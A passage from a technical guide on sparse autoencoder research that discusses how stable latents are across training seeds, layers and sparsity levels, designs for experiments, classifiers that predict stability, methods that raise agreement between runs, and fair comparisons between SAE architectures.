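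| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2 / 65.3 | 2.7 / 64.7 | 2.1 / 58.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3 / 56.3 | 1.2 / 54.8 | 2.4 / 48.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5 / 68.1 | 0.8 / 62.9 | 2.0 / 50.9 |

In GPT-2 with 16,384 latents, the unstable share falls from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10. With 65,536 latents it falls only from 8.8% to 4.0%. The size of the interaction is the effect of width at one layer minus its effect at the other:

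$$(4.0 - 3.1) - (8.8 - 21.9) = 14.0 \text{ percentage points}.$$

This would be zero if width and layer did not interact. A wider SAE removes much of the instability at layer 4 but adds a little at layer 10, so a claim about the effect of width on GPT-2 needs to specify the layer.

Pythia doesn't follow this pattern. At the largest width, its unstable share rises from 4.9% at layer 4 to 46.8% at layer 7, then falls to 11.4% at layer 10. The paper doesn't explain the jump. It could be a real property of that layer or a fault in training, such as a large number of dead latents.

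Paulo and Belrose found roughly constant overlap across the middle layers and less in the early and last layers. In their experiments, wider SAEs always had less overlap, which was not the case at layer 4 of GPT-2 and Pythia. Paulo and Belrose's stricter matching rule and use of MLP outputs could explain the difference. On GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small model, SAEs on MLP outputs agreed more across seeds than SAEs on the residual stream, but on Pythia they agreed less.

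Stability across seeds is also correlated with persistence across layers. Using 21 SAEs at each layer of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match at the next layer. If latent 4,112 passes a seed test and then has a match at layer 13, these aren't two independent successes.

When two choices change together, their effects are hard to separate. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, the share of matched latents with the same effect on the output was higher at layer 11 of DINOv2 than at layer 6. But the SAEs compared had 6,144 latents at layer 6 and 3,072 at layer 11, so width may account for some of the difference.

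None of these latent-matching experiments varies $k$ and layer together, so they don't show whether raising $k$ reduces agreement more at early layers than at late ones. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* comes closer to a three-way test by comparing two seeds at layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 for several sparsity coefficients. It reports that the training runs were robust to the seed. But two seeds give only one pair per setting, so the comparison can't show how much agreement varies from pair to pair.

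### One setting with two different results

Gerasimov and colleagues report two different results for TopK SAEs at layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents and, apparently, the default $k$ of 64. In their comparison of designs, 9.8% of latents are unstable and 52.2% are stable. In their comparison of layers, the figures are 8.0% and 44.7%. The stable shares differ by 7.5 points, more than half of the 12-point change that came from raising $k$ from 32 to 80.

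A different number of seeds could produce such a gap, because the cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.95 apply to estimates. The main experiment compares each anchor with 95 other SAEs. The paper doesn't give the number for its table of layers and widths, but its plot of GPT-2's layers uses 21 SAEs, so each anchor there is compared with 20 others.

A latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.9 needs at least 91 matches in 95 comparisons to count as stable, which happens 3% of the time. With 20 comparisons it needs at least 19, which happens 39% of the time. Likewise, a latent with a probability of 0.1 counts as unstable 3% of the time with 95 comparisons and 39% of the time with 20. Using 21 SAEs, which gives 20 comparisons, would therefore move latents from the middle into the stable and unstable groups and raise both groups' shares, but both shares are lower in the table of layers.

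Some other numbers of seeds would have the opposite effect. With 19 comparisons, a latent must match in every comparison to count as stable. A latent with a true match probability of 0.98 would qualify 68% of the time, compared with 96% for 95 comparisons. So the number of seeds might still explain the gap, though not if there were 21 SAEs. Comparisons within each table are safer than comparisons between them, and any study that reports stable and unstable shares should state how many SAEs it used for each share.

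### Agreement does not show that latents are correct

Song and colleagues recommend in their preprint choosing the $k$ that gives the highest agreement between seeds. They argue that agreement should peak at the right value, because too large a $k$ lets each run select different latents and too small a $k$ makes each run represent concepts inconsistently.

Experiments on language models have not shown such a peak. In all three studies that report values, agreement was highest at the lowest $k$ tested, which was 20 for Song and colleagues, 32 for Gerasimov and colleagues and 64 for Lim and colleagues. Yet Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence from decoder similarity and sparse probing suggests that the right L0 for Gemma 2 2B is around 200. At layer 12 of that model, only 1.3% of latents were unstable in an SAE that presumably had the default $k$ of 64, which their evidence suggests is much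 too low.

These results are compatible because comparing seeds reveals only the errors that differ from run to run. In the earlier example with two features and one active latent, every successful run would learn the same tilted latent, so the dictionaries would agree perfectly even though they were all wrong. Absorption also becomes more common at lower L0, where TopK SAEs agree more across seeds. Paulo and Belrose take this as a sign that absorption isn't the main cause of disagreement between seeds.

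The best evidence for using agreement between seeds as a measure comes from artificial data. Choi and colleagues varied the number of true features and how unequal their frequencies were. Across designs and settings, agreement correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. But they kept the average number of active features at 60 throughout and set $k$ to 60 in the TopK SAEs, so the experiment didn't test what happens when L0 is wrong. Recovery also ranged from almost perfect to almost none, and over such a range the correlation would be high even if small differences in agreement didn't reflect differences in recovery. Choi and colleagues recommend agreement only as a complementary measure.

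In their tests on real activations, removing near-duplicate latents improved the dictionary but lowered agreement between seeds. One version of ConSDL on CLIP, an image model, had an average decoder similarity of 0.85 between seeds, but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were near-duplicates. Adding a penalty on similar latents left one near-duplicate and reduced the similarity between seeds to 0.78. On Pythia 160M, the same penalty removed all 3,191 near-duplicates and reduced the similarity from 0.84 to 0.81.

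The team should therefore choose its range of $k$ using measures that don't involve agreement, such as decoder similarity within each SAE and sparse probing, and then measure agreement within that range. If agreement is lower at $k = 128$ than at 32, the team will need more seeds at 128, but it shouldn't go back to 32 for that reason. The team should also report explained variance and the numbers of dead and duplicate latents at each setting.

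### Three ways to arrange the runs

Suppose the team wants to test three seeds at layers 6, 12 and 18, with $k = 16$, 32 and 128. It could train an SAE for every combination or for a smaller set of combinations.

A full grid has 27 runs, with three seeds for each of the nine combinations of layer and $k$. It's best to use 27 different seeds, for the same reason as in the layer sweep.

A Latin square has nine runs. Each combination of layer and $k$ gets one seed, and each seed appears once in every row and column:

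| | $k = 16$ | $k = 32$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | seed A | seed B | seed C |
| Layer 12 | seed B | seed C | seed A |
| Layer 18 | seed C | seed A | seed B |

Any two runs in the square differ in at least two of the three choices, so no pair differs only in its seed and the design can't measure agreement between seeds. It can still show how an average score, such as the share of latents with good descriptions, changes with layer or with $k$. But if the score at layer 18 and $k = 128$ is unexpectedly low, the team can't tell whether the combination or the seed caused it.

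The smallest design has seven runs around a centre point, here layer 12 with $k = 32$. Three runs use the centre settings with different seeds, one run uses each of the other two layers, and one uses each of the other two values of $k$. The four outer runs also need new seeds, so the team should compare their overlap with the centre runs to the overlap among the centre runs.

To compare the precision of these designs, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a score between seeds. The average of $m$ runs has variance $\sigma^2/m$, and the variances of two independent averages add up when the team subtracts one from the other. For the difference between layer 12 and another layer, the standard errors are

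$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{9}+\tfrac{1}{9}} = 0.47\,\sigma, \qquad \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.82\,\sigma, \qquad \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+1} = 1.15\,\sigma$$

for the grid, the square and the centre-point design, respectively. The second value assumes that layer and $k$ don't interact.

| Design | Runs | Pairs that differ only in seed | Interactions it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 27 | 27, three for each combination | Layer with $k$, and whether seed agreement depends on either or on both together |
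| Latin square | 9 | None | None reliably, because an interaction of layer with $k$ looks like a difference between seeds |
| Centre point with single changes | 7 | 3, all at the centre | None |

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it is harder to measure than a simple effect. Even in the full grid, an interaction estimated from two layers and two values of $k$ has a standard error of $1.15\,\sigma$.

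The Pythia results show that changing one setting at a time can badly mispredict the effect of changing two together. That experiment varied width instead of $k$. At layer 7 with 32,768 latents, 9.6% of latents were unstable. Moving to layer 4 added 1.3 percentage points, and widening to 65,536 latents added 37.2. If the two effects added up, the wider SAE at layer 4 would have 48.1% unstable latents, but the measured value was 4.9%.

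With one more run than the centre-point design, the team could train two seeds at each combination of two layers and two values of $k$. These eight runs can reveal every interaction among the chosen values, but not what happens at layers or values of $k$ in between. Because each combination has only one pair of seeds, they also don't show how much one pair differs from another.

### Matching the design to the claim

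To test the claim that SAEs at layer 12 learn a latent for legal citations, most runs should be at the centre of the plan, layer 12 with $k = 32$. The claim doesn't imply a match at other layers, and three seeds per combination are too few to show much about one latent. With 27 new runs, the team could train 15 SAEs at $k = 32$ and six each at 16 and 128, all at layer 12. Matches in at least 12 of the 15 would show, at 95% confidence, that most new SAEs at $k = 32$ contain the latent. The runs at the other two values would show whether the result is specific to $k = 32$, if the team also checks how much overall agreement changes with $k$. A missing match at 128 is less surprising if most other latents also have no match there.

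A causal claim needs a similar set of runs at the layer of the intervention. The team would ablate the matching feature in each new SAE and compare the effects on the output, as well as counting matches.

Testing the claim that the model represents citations at certain layers takes fewer SAEs, because the classifier on raw activations already covers every layer. The SAEs only need to show whether a small group of latents can separate citations from other text at each layer and $k$. Nine runs in a Latin square are enough for a first look if earlier runs have shown that the accuracy of this separation barely changes with the seed. If it does change, the team needs at least two seeds per combination of layer and $k$.

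Claims about trends in a whole dictionary, such as "late layers have more interpretable latents", need the full grid or an 18-run version with two seeds per combination. Rankings of architectures need a separate grid for each architecture, so the number of runs grows quickly. Choi and colleagues needed 756 training runs to cover three widths, three sparsity levels and three seeds for seven methods on four models. Even so, they studied only one layer per model, and all four models have activations with just 768 dimensions.

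The team can start with a smaller design and extend it to the full grid later. The seven runs around the centre are already part of that grid, so 20 more complete it. A team that starts with the Latin square can complete the grid by running two more seeds for each combination of layer and sparsity.

### Predicting stability from a single run

Lim and colleagues offer a cheaper way to estimate which latents would reappear. They compute six statistics for each latent in one SAE and use them in a logistic regression that predicts whether the latent is stable:

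- how often the latent activates
- its average strength when active
- neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the ten nearest in the same SAE
- how much the reconstruction error rises when the latent is set to zero
- the length of its encoder direction
- its encoder bias

At $k = 64$ on Pythia 70M, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.869. This is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. Activation frequency alone scored only 0.610, while neighbour crowding scored 0.816. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that many latents represent in every run.

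The crowding result doesn't seem to be an artefact of matching. When the researchers matched latents to a randomly rotated copy of the other dictionary and used the closest pairs as false labels, crowding predicted those labels no better than chance. Near-duplicates were also rare in these SAEs.

The classifier needs labels from several seeds once, but it can then move to other models:

| Classifier from Pythia 70M applied to | AUROC | AUROC of a classifier fitted on the target's own labels |
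|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.772 | 0.823 |

These values depend on rescaling each statistic to the target model's own mean and spread, which requires no labels. Without that step, the score on GPT-2 was 0.414, worse than guessing, because the contribution to reconstruction varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia 70M and overwhelmed the other statistics.

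Transfer between training lengths was much worse. A classifier fitted after 50 million tokens scored at most 0.697 on the same model after a billion. Only 15% of the labelled latents were stable at the earlier point, compared with 76% at the later one.

An AUROC of 0.869 also leaves considerable uncertainty about any one latent. If the classifier's scores are normally distributed with equal spread for stable and unstable latents, a cutoff with equal error rates in both groups classifies about 79% of each group correctly. With 76% of latents stable, 92% of those labeled stable are stable, but only 54% of those labeled unstable are unstable.

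Real use would be harder than this test because Lim and colleagues left out the latents that are most difficult to classify, those that matched in some of the other SAEs but not all. Most of their labels come from two comparisons per latent, though a check with five seeds gave similar results. The experiments cover only TopK SAEs at one middle layer of each model. The AUROC fell from 0.863 at $k = 128$ to 0.708 at $k = 256$, and they didn't test whether a classifier trained at one $k$ works at another. The classifier therefore can't fill in missing combinations of layer and $k$ in a grid.

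A classifier by Gerasimov and colleagues, which predicts from a latent's decoder direction whether the latent is unstable, is harder to reuse. It works nearly as well on another seed as on the one used to fit it, but it can't be applied to a model with a different number of dimensions, and its labels come from many SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on little data share few latents with fully trained ones, so shorter training runs aren't a good substitute for full ones.

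The six statistics are most useful before the team decides what to retrain. If latent 4,112 is one of 50 candidates for a paper, the team can use the statistics to rank all 50 in the SAE it already has, then check the most promising ones in SAEs trained with new seeds. It should still train those SAEs before claiming that any of the latents reappear, and mention in the paper that it started with 50 candidates.

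## What to do when a feature does not reappear

Suppose the team trains 15 new SAEs at layer 12 with $k = 32$ and finds a match for latent 4,112 in only two of them. At 95% confidence, the latent reappears in at most 36% of runs, so the team can't claim that SAEs at layer 12 learn a latent for legal citations. The claim it can make instead depends on why the matches are missing. It makes sense to start with the explanations that take the least work to check.

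1. **Dead or rarely active latents.** Count how often latent 4,112 activates on held-out text and how many latents in each new SAE activate at all. If one token in 100,000 belongs to a citation, a billion training tokens contain 10,000 examples, but 10 million contain only 100. A second check needs only the saved weights. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, take the inner product of a latent's encoder and decoder directions. In the public SAEs they examined, many latents had values near 1 and a substantial group had values near 0. The score had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely a latent matched one in a larger SAE, so a value near 0 is a warning but doesn't settle the matter.
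2. **Too little training.** If the latents are active, compute the best cosine similarity with latent 4,112 at several checkpoints of each new run. If it is still rising at the end, train longer. If it has been flat for a long time, more tokens probably won't help.
3. **A threshold that just misses.** List the final cosines. Values around 0.65, together with activations that correlate at 0.9, suggest the same latent with a slightly different direction. Values around 0.2 don't. Near misses are unlikely to explain most failures, because EleutherAI dropped the 0.7 threshold, required only that encoder and decoder pick the same partner, and still found more than 30% of latents unshared in some comparisons.
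4. **A split or a merger.** Compare firing sets, as in the sparsity sweep. After a split, a few new latents divide the tokens of latent 4,112 among themselves. After a merger, one new latent is active on all those tokens and on other text too, such as page references.
5. **A shared subspace.** Here the new latents cut across the old one. Each is active on some citations and on much else, and no small group reproduces the activity of latent 4,112. Take the latents that are often active together with it, do the same for citations in a new SAE, and compare the two groups with the subspace score and its baseline of randomly chosen latents.

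### Why several bases fit the same plane

Suppose that some of the activations fill a plane evenly in all directions, and that an SAE has three latents for it. One seed puts them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. In both dictionaries, any vector in the plane is an exact sum of positive amounts of the two latents on either side of it. For a vector of length one at angle $\varphi$, between latents at $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the amounts are

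$$z_\alpha = \frac{\sin(\beta-\varphi)}{\sin(\beta-\alpha)}, \qquad z_\beta = \frac{\sin(\varphi-\alpha)}{\sin(\beta-\alpha)}.$$

Let the model represent one concept at 30 degrees and another at 90 degrees.

| Concept | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.15 on the 0° latent, 0.58 on the 120° latent | 1.15 on the 60° latent, 0.58 on the 300° latent |
| 90° | 0.58 on the 0° latent, 1.15 on the 120° latent | 1.15 on the 60° latent, 0.58 on the 180° latent |

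Both dictionaries reconstruct both concepts without error from two active latents. The closest latents in the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none of them counts as a match. Their descriptions would differ as well. The first SAE has a separate latent that responds most strongly to each concept, while the second has one latent that responds strongly to both. (A real encoder with a single layer can't produce these amounts exactly, but with evenly spread data its average error is the same at every rotation.)

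When data cluster in a few directions, training can favour one dictionary over the other. A vector at 0 degrees takes one latent from the first SAE, with an activation of 1, or two from the second, with activations that sum to 2. An L1 penalty therefore favours the first dictionary. A TopK SAE benefits from using one latent instead of two only if the free slot is useful for another latent. This may partly explain why ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs on GPT-2.

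### Unstable latents in GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues think that much of the disagreement between seeds arises this way. Their first piece of evidence is the effective rank of a group of latents, which estimates how many dimensions the group's decoder directions use. If $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value divided by the sum of them all, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

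Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10. In GPT-2, the effective rank was about 500 for unstable latents (65% of the 768 dimensions) and about 620 for stable latents (81%). The comparison used groups of equal size because a larger group would fill more dimensions.

Their second piece of evidence is that this region is in the same place in each SAE. The close subspace scores between seeds support this, as does their classifier for unstable latents. The classifier uses only decoder directions and transfers to a new seed with an F1 score of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every latent unstable.

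One test of whether a shared subspace is enough to cause instability used artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features point in generic directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each data point is the sum of eight randomly chosen features, so on average 1.6 of them come from the plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the sum of two plane features doesn't determine which two were added.

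TopK SAEs trained on these data recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the 20 plane features reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true features poorly, but the subspaces they spanned were still clearly more similar across seeds than random subspaces. The same contrast appeared with other subspace sizes and values of $k$.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the 25%, because two sets of four evenly spaced latents in a plane match at the 0.7 threshold however one set is rotated relative to the other. So the SAEs must have few latents in the plane, large gaps between those latents, or latents with components outside the plane.

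The reconstruction errors contained information about the 20 true features. Gerasimov and colleagues selected data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the contributions of all other latents, and grouped the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true plane features than the original latents were. The method requires knowing how many features to look for, and retraining the encoder around the new directions didn't improve the reconstruction, so they present it as a diagnostic rather than a training method.

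The artificial data show that a shared subspace can cause instability but, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, not that it causes most of the instability in GPT-2. The shared subspace in the artificial data is also only a plane, while the region in GPT-2 has about 500 dimensions, which is most of the residual stream. For latent 4,112, the team would learn almost nothing from knowing that citations lie somewhere in those 500 dimensions, so it would need to find a much smaller subspace.

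### Concepts that take up more than one direction

The plane in the artificial data holds 20 separate features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) instead studies single concepts that need several dimensions. A manifold is, loosely, a curved region with few dimensions of its own. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for days of the week form a loop, and those for temperatures, ages and colours form other smooth shapes. Moving an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, so the shapes affect what the model does.

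An SAE can represent such a shape in different ways:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape and is active everywhere on it. A circle needs only the few directions that span its plane.
- In tiling, each latent covers one stretch of the shape, as if one latent handled Monday and Tuesday and another handled Wednesday.
- In dilution, many latents with overlapping stretches are active at once, and no small group is enough.

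Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and mostly found dilution. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a shape even when there were already many more latents than the shape has dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that each responded to one last digit, and so were active every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. In artificial data with 48 known shapes, TopK SAEs captured the shapes best with about $k = 4$ active latents, and did worse with fewer or more.

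One explanation for disagreement between seeds is that a concept can be represented by a shape in activation space that many different sets of latents cover equally well. A legal citation might be such a concept, because its volume number varies over a long range. One SAE could have a latent for volumes 300 to 400 of the Supreme Court reports, and another could have one for volumes 350 to 450, without either being wrong.

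This is plausible, but the main experiments compare designs and sparsity levels and don't match latents between seeds. It also only partly fits the GPT-2 results, where the unstable latents mostly responded to spelling and not to smooth quantities like years or temperatures. Spelling could still occupy a region with several dimensions, but neither paper tests this.

The paper is more directly useful for finding groups of latents. Its method records whether each latent is on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$) for each token and fits the Ising model from physics,

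$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active. A large positive coupling $J_{ij}$ means that two latents tend to be active together, as in capture, while a large negative one means that one tends to be active when the other is not, as in tiling. Latents with strong couplings of either sign probably belong to the same concept.

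The couplings correctly sorted nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The simpler probability that one latent is active given that another is also sorted them correctly, but cosine similarity between decoder directions did not. The test was small, and the researchers had chosen the latents with labelled data. Still, it is a good reason for the team to form its group from latents that are active together rather than from those that point in similar directions. If a few latents each activate on a different kind of citation, the group should include all of them.

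### Training methods that raise agreement

Researchers can try to reduce the disagreement rather than explain it. To do this, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from SAEs trained with several seeds, adding each latent only if its cosine similarity to every latent already in the pool was below 0.7. They then counted how many of the SAEs contained each pooled latent, used the 16,384 most frequent ones to initialize a new SAE, and trained it briefly on about two million tokens.

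The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Its sparse probing score rose from 0.656 to 0.673 and its mean auto-interpretation score from 0.818 to 0.850. Its scores on two SAEBench tests of how well latents isolate a concept fell slightly (0.269 to 0.258 and 0.107 to 0.090). An SAE built from the least frequent latents did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same short training. The share of unstable latents was already low with a modest number of source SAEs.

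Some of the selected latents became less reproducible during the brief training, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction. Pooling also multiplies the training effort by the number of seeds. To test whether pooled latents reappear, a team has to check them against SAEs that didn't contribute to the pool.

In earlier work on ensembling, Gadgil and others keep every latent, whether or not it reappears. The simplest form, bagging, joins the latents of all the runs into one large dictionary. Eight SAEs with 16,384 latents each would give 131,072, including up to eight near-copies of each stable latent. A second form, boosting, trains each new SAE on the error that the earlier ones left. Both can cover more features than one SAE does, but neither makes a latent from one run more likely to appear in the next.

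Weight regularisation is the penalty on large weights that Jedryszek and Crook also tried on MNIST. In TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, it raised the strictly shared fraction of live latents from under 2% to about 35%. But it also killed most of the dictionary, leaving only 1,699 live latents at $k = 40$. The number of shared latents therefore rose from fewer than 330 to about 600, a much smaller improvement than the increase in the percentage.

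The same SAEs had better results in steering, where the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. That comparison leaves out the 115 of 300 sampled latents for which the regularised SAE had no valid description. Counting them all as failures would lower the rate from 13.0% to 8%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly finds a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features. They didn't train one to test this.

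*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends the Matryoshka design. A Matryoshka SAE uses only a handful of cutoffs, so the latents between two of them can still swap places. An ordered SAE uses every possible cutoff, training the first latent to reconstruct as much as it can alone, then the first two together, and so on. The paper proves that the best ordered SAE recovers the true features from most to least frequent, but the proof assumes data for which the dictionary is already unique apart from order. Matching algorithms ignore order, so the theorem gives no reason to expect more matches.

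On artificial data with 100 features, ordered SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs (0.66 versus 0.57) and were more similar to the true features (0.81 versus 0.48). In a second artificial setting, used earlier by Song and colleagues, they agreed about as well as other designs. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, they agreed less on average than Matryoshka SAEs. Only their early latents agreed more, and the advantage over one Matryoshka version disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. An ordered SAE could help with a claim about a common, general feature, but probably not with one about legal citations.

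Aligned training, the method that Brzozowski and Chung propose, forces the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. The reason is simple. If a single latent reconstructs $x$ perfectly, then $x$ must be a multiple of its decoder direction $d$, and an encoder direction $e$ with no bias gives the right multiple only if $e \cdot d = 1$. Training adjusts a free vector $a$ for each latent, and the encoder direction is

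$$e = a + \frac{1 - a\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d.$$

Aligned training adds no new settings to tune. In ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 20% of latents were dead after standard training and almost none after aligned training. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and $k = 20$, aligned TopK SAEs agreed more across seeds than standard ones throughout training. Reconstruction also improved, although the gains for TopK came mainly at particular sparsity levels.

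Brzozowski and Chung attribute the better agreement to the removal of a rotational degree of freedom. The constraint stops the encoder direction from turning at right angles to the decoder direction, but both can still turn together. In the plane with three latents, every rotation can satisfy the constraint, so aligned training can't determine which basis is learned when several fit equally well. Its benefit more likely comes from having fewer dead and badly formed latents.

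### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

Archetypal SAEs restrict where the decoder directions can go. Fel and colleagues introduced them for image models in *Archetypal SAE* (2025) and reported that they make dictionaries much more stable. The method first uses k-means clustering to find a set of typical activation vectors, the rows of a matrix $C$. Each decoder direction must then be a weighted average of these vectors,

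$$D = WC,$$

where the weights in each row of $W$ are non-negative and add up to 1. A relaxed version also lets each direction move a limited distance $\delta$ away from its average.

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung object that this stability comes from a shared starting point. Their concurrent paper, *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), points out that the standard code computes $C$ once for all seeds and starts $W$ as the identity matrix, so each direction begins at one of the typical vectors. Two runs of the archetypal SAE therefore start with identical decoders. The encoders and the order of the data still differ, but training doesn't have to bring two unrelated decoders together, as it does for ordinary SAEs with random initial weights.

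Stability means that two runs agree at the end, while stabilisation means that runs with different starts move towards each other. One experiment measured stabilisation by tracking the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between two decoders over 50 million tokens on layer 6 of Pythia 160M. For ordinary TopK SAEs, the distance fell to 0.17. For archetypal SAEs with the standard start, it was zero throughout. When the archetypal SAEs started from random weights, it fell from 0.88 to only 0.35, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

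In a second experiment, an ordinary TopK SAE started from the same k-means initialization. The table shows the explained variance and the distance between matched latents, for image patches from DINOv2 and for Pythia.

| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia: distance | Pythia: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
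| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, k-means start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start agreed best, without any archetypal constraint. (The archetypal runs differ by 0.170 here but by zero in the tracking experiment, probably because the two experiments used different training set-ups.)

Another objection is that k-means centres can look similar whatever they represent, because they all point roughly towards the activations' average vector when that vector is large. The average cosine between centres was 0.36 for Pythia and 0.30 for DINOv2, and about zero after subtracting the average vector. According to Brzozowski and Chung, Fel and colleagues describe a step that would remove the average but leave it out of their public code.

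The argument about the shared start is convincing, because the ordinary SAE in the last row reproduces the effect without the constraint. The evidence that the constraint slows convergence is weaker. It comes from one layer of one small model, with one group of settings, and longer training could change the result. The image experiment used only pictures of rabbits. Brzozowski and Chung also promote a competing method, but Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text either. Archetypal SAEs may still have other uses, since directions that stay close to real data may be easier to interpret.

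Any method in this group can fail in the same way, so a paper that reports better agreement should also report how similar the decoders were before training. The same check catches a shared seed.

### Rewording the claim about latent 4,112

The team can use the diagnosis to decide what it can claim about the SAEs it has already trained. A new training method won't fix a claim about those SAEs.

| Finding | Claim that the team could make |
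|---|---|
| The best cosines are just below 0.7 and the activations agree | "New SAEs contain a latent that is active on the same citations, with a median cosine of 0.65 to the original." |
| The latent splits or merges | "In most new SAEs, a group of at most four latents separates citations from other text." |
| The groups share a small subspace | "Latents that respond to citations span a similar ten-dimensional subspace with each seed, but their directions in it vary." |
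| Different latents have the same effect | "In each new SAE, ablating the latents that best detect citations makes the model worse at completing them." |
| Only the raw activations pass | "After layer 12, a linear classifier can distinguish citations from other text." |

The causal claim and the subspace claim need separate controls. For the causal claim, the team should choose the latents on one half of its labelled text, ablate them on the other half, and compare the effect with that of ablating equally active control latents. For the subspace claim, it should subtract each activation's component in the subspace and compare the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size. This test can be informative when the subspace has ten dimensions, but removing 500 would damage almost everything the model does.

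A claim about the whole dictionary may also hold when individual features do not reappear. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) studies SAEs on language models that have had some of their weights removed. Only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents had a match across seeds, so the study could hardly follow individual latents. But the match rate fell consistently as pruning increased, from 2.7% in the full Gemma 3 model to 2.1% with 60% of the weights removed, and in most conditions it varied by less than 0.2 percentage points between pairs of seeds. That supports a claim about the trend. The study also cites this consistency across seeds to justify using a single seed for its other comparisons, but a steady match rate doesn't show that other statistics are equally steady.

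The team should test the reworded claim on SAEs and text that it didn't use to develop the claim, since the best of many groups and subspaces can look good by luck. Five more seeds would be enough for a first check of a group of latents, if the team first sets the rule for choosing the group.

If the classifier on raw activations does no better than chance on well-matched text, or if ablating the groups has no more effect than ablating the controls, the team should withdraw the corresponding claim about the model. It can still publish the original SAE with its seed and $k$, and describe latent 4,112 as a citation detector in that SAE only, with the latent's measured precision and recall.

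## Compare two architectures and meet reviewers' checks

When one architecture scores higher than another, the difference can come from the designs, the settings, the training seeds or the test used to score them. Suppose the team has a new SAE design and wants to show that it beats TopK.

### What to hold equal

Both designs should have the same width and train on the same number of tokens, using activations from the same layer in the same order. Karvonen and colleagues did this for the SAEs in SAEBench, which all trained on 500 million tokens in identical order. Two designs can still use different amounts of compute on the same number of tokens. If the new design takes twice as long per token, the team should also show a TopK SAE trained on twice as many tokens.

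The better-scoring architecture can change during training. When Karvonen and colleagues tested TopK and ReLU SAEs at checkpoints between 5 million and 500 million tokens, many scores had made most of their gains by 50 million. A design that learns faster could score higher at that point and lose its lead later, so the team should compare at two or more checkpoints. If the claim includes agreement between seeds, the team should use longer training runs, because Liu saw agreement rise long after reconstruction had levelled off.

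Two architectures trained with the same settings may not be equally well tuned, since a learning rate of 0.0003 may suit one and hold back the other. In SynthSAEBench, the benchmark with artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many latents in their Matryoshka SAEs were dead at low L0. They wrote a new auxiliary loss that revives dead latents separately at each Matryoshka level. This improved the Matryoshka scores, most of all at low L0, so the design would have looked worse against the others without it. In a fair comparison, researchers give the baseline as many trial runs as the new design and report the number.

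L0 is the hardest setting to match. In the GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 58 explained 0.884 of the variance, and a TopK SAE with an L0 of 48 explained 0.882. JumpReLU seems slightly ahead, but it also used ten more latents per token. The TopK SAE with an L0 of 64 explained 0.892. On a straight line between the two TopK values, an L0 of 58 gives

$$0.882 + \tfrac{10}{16}\,(0.892 - 0.882) = 0.888,$$

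so at equal sparsity JumpReLU was about 0.004 behind.

For designs with a sparsity penalty, the team can adjust the penalty coefficient during training. SynthSAEBench has a controller that does this using a running average of L0. It raises the coefficient when the average is above the target and lowers it when the average is below. It makes much smaller adjustments while L0 is already moving towards the target, which prevents overshooting.

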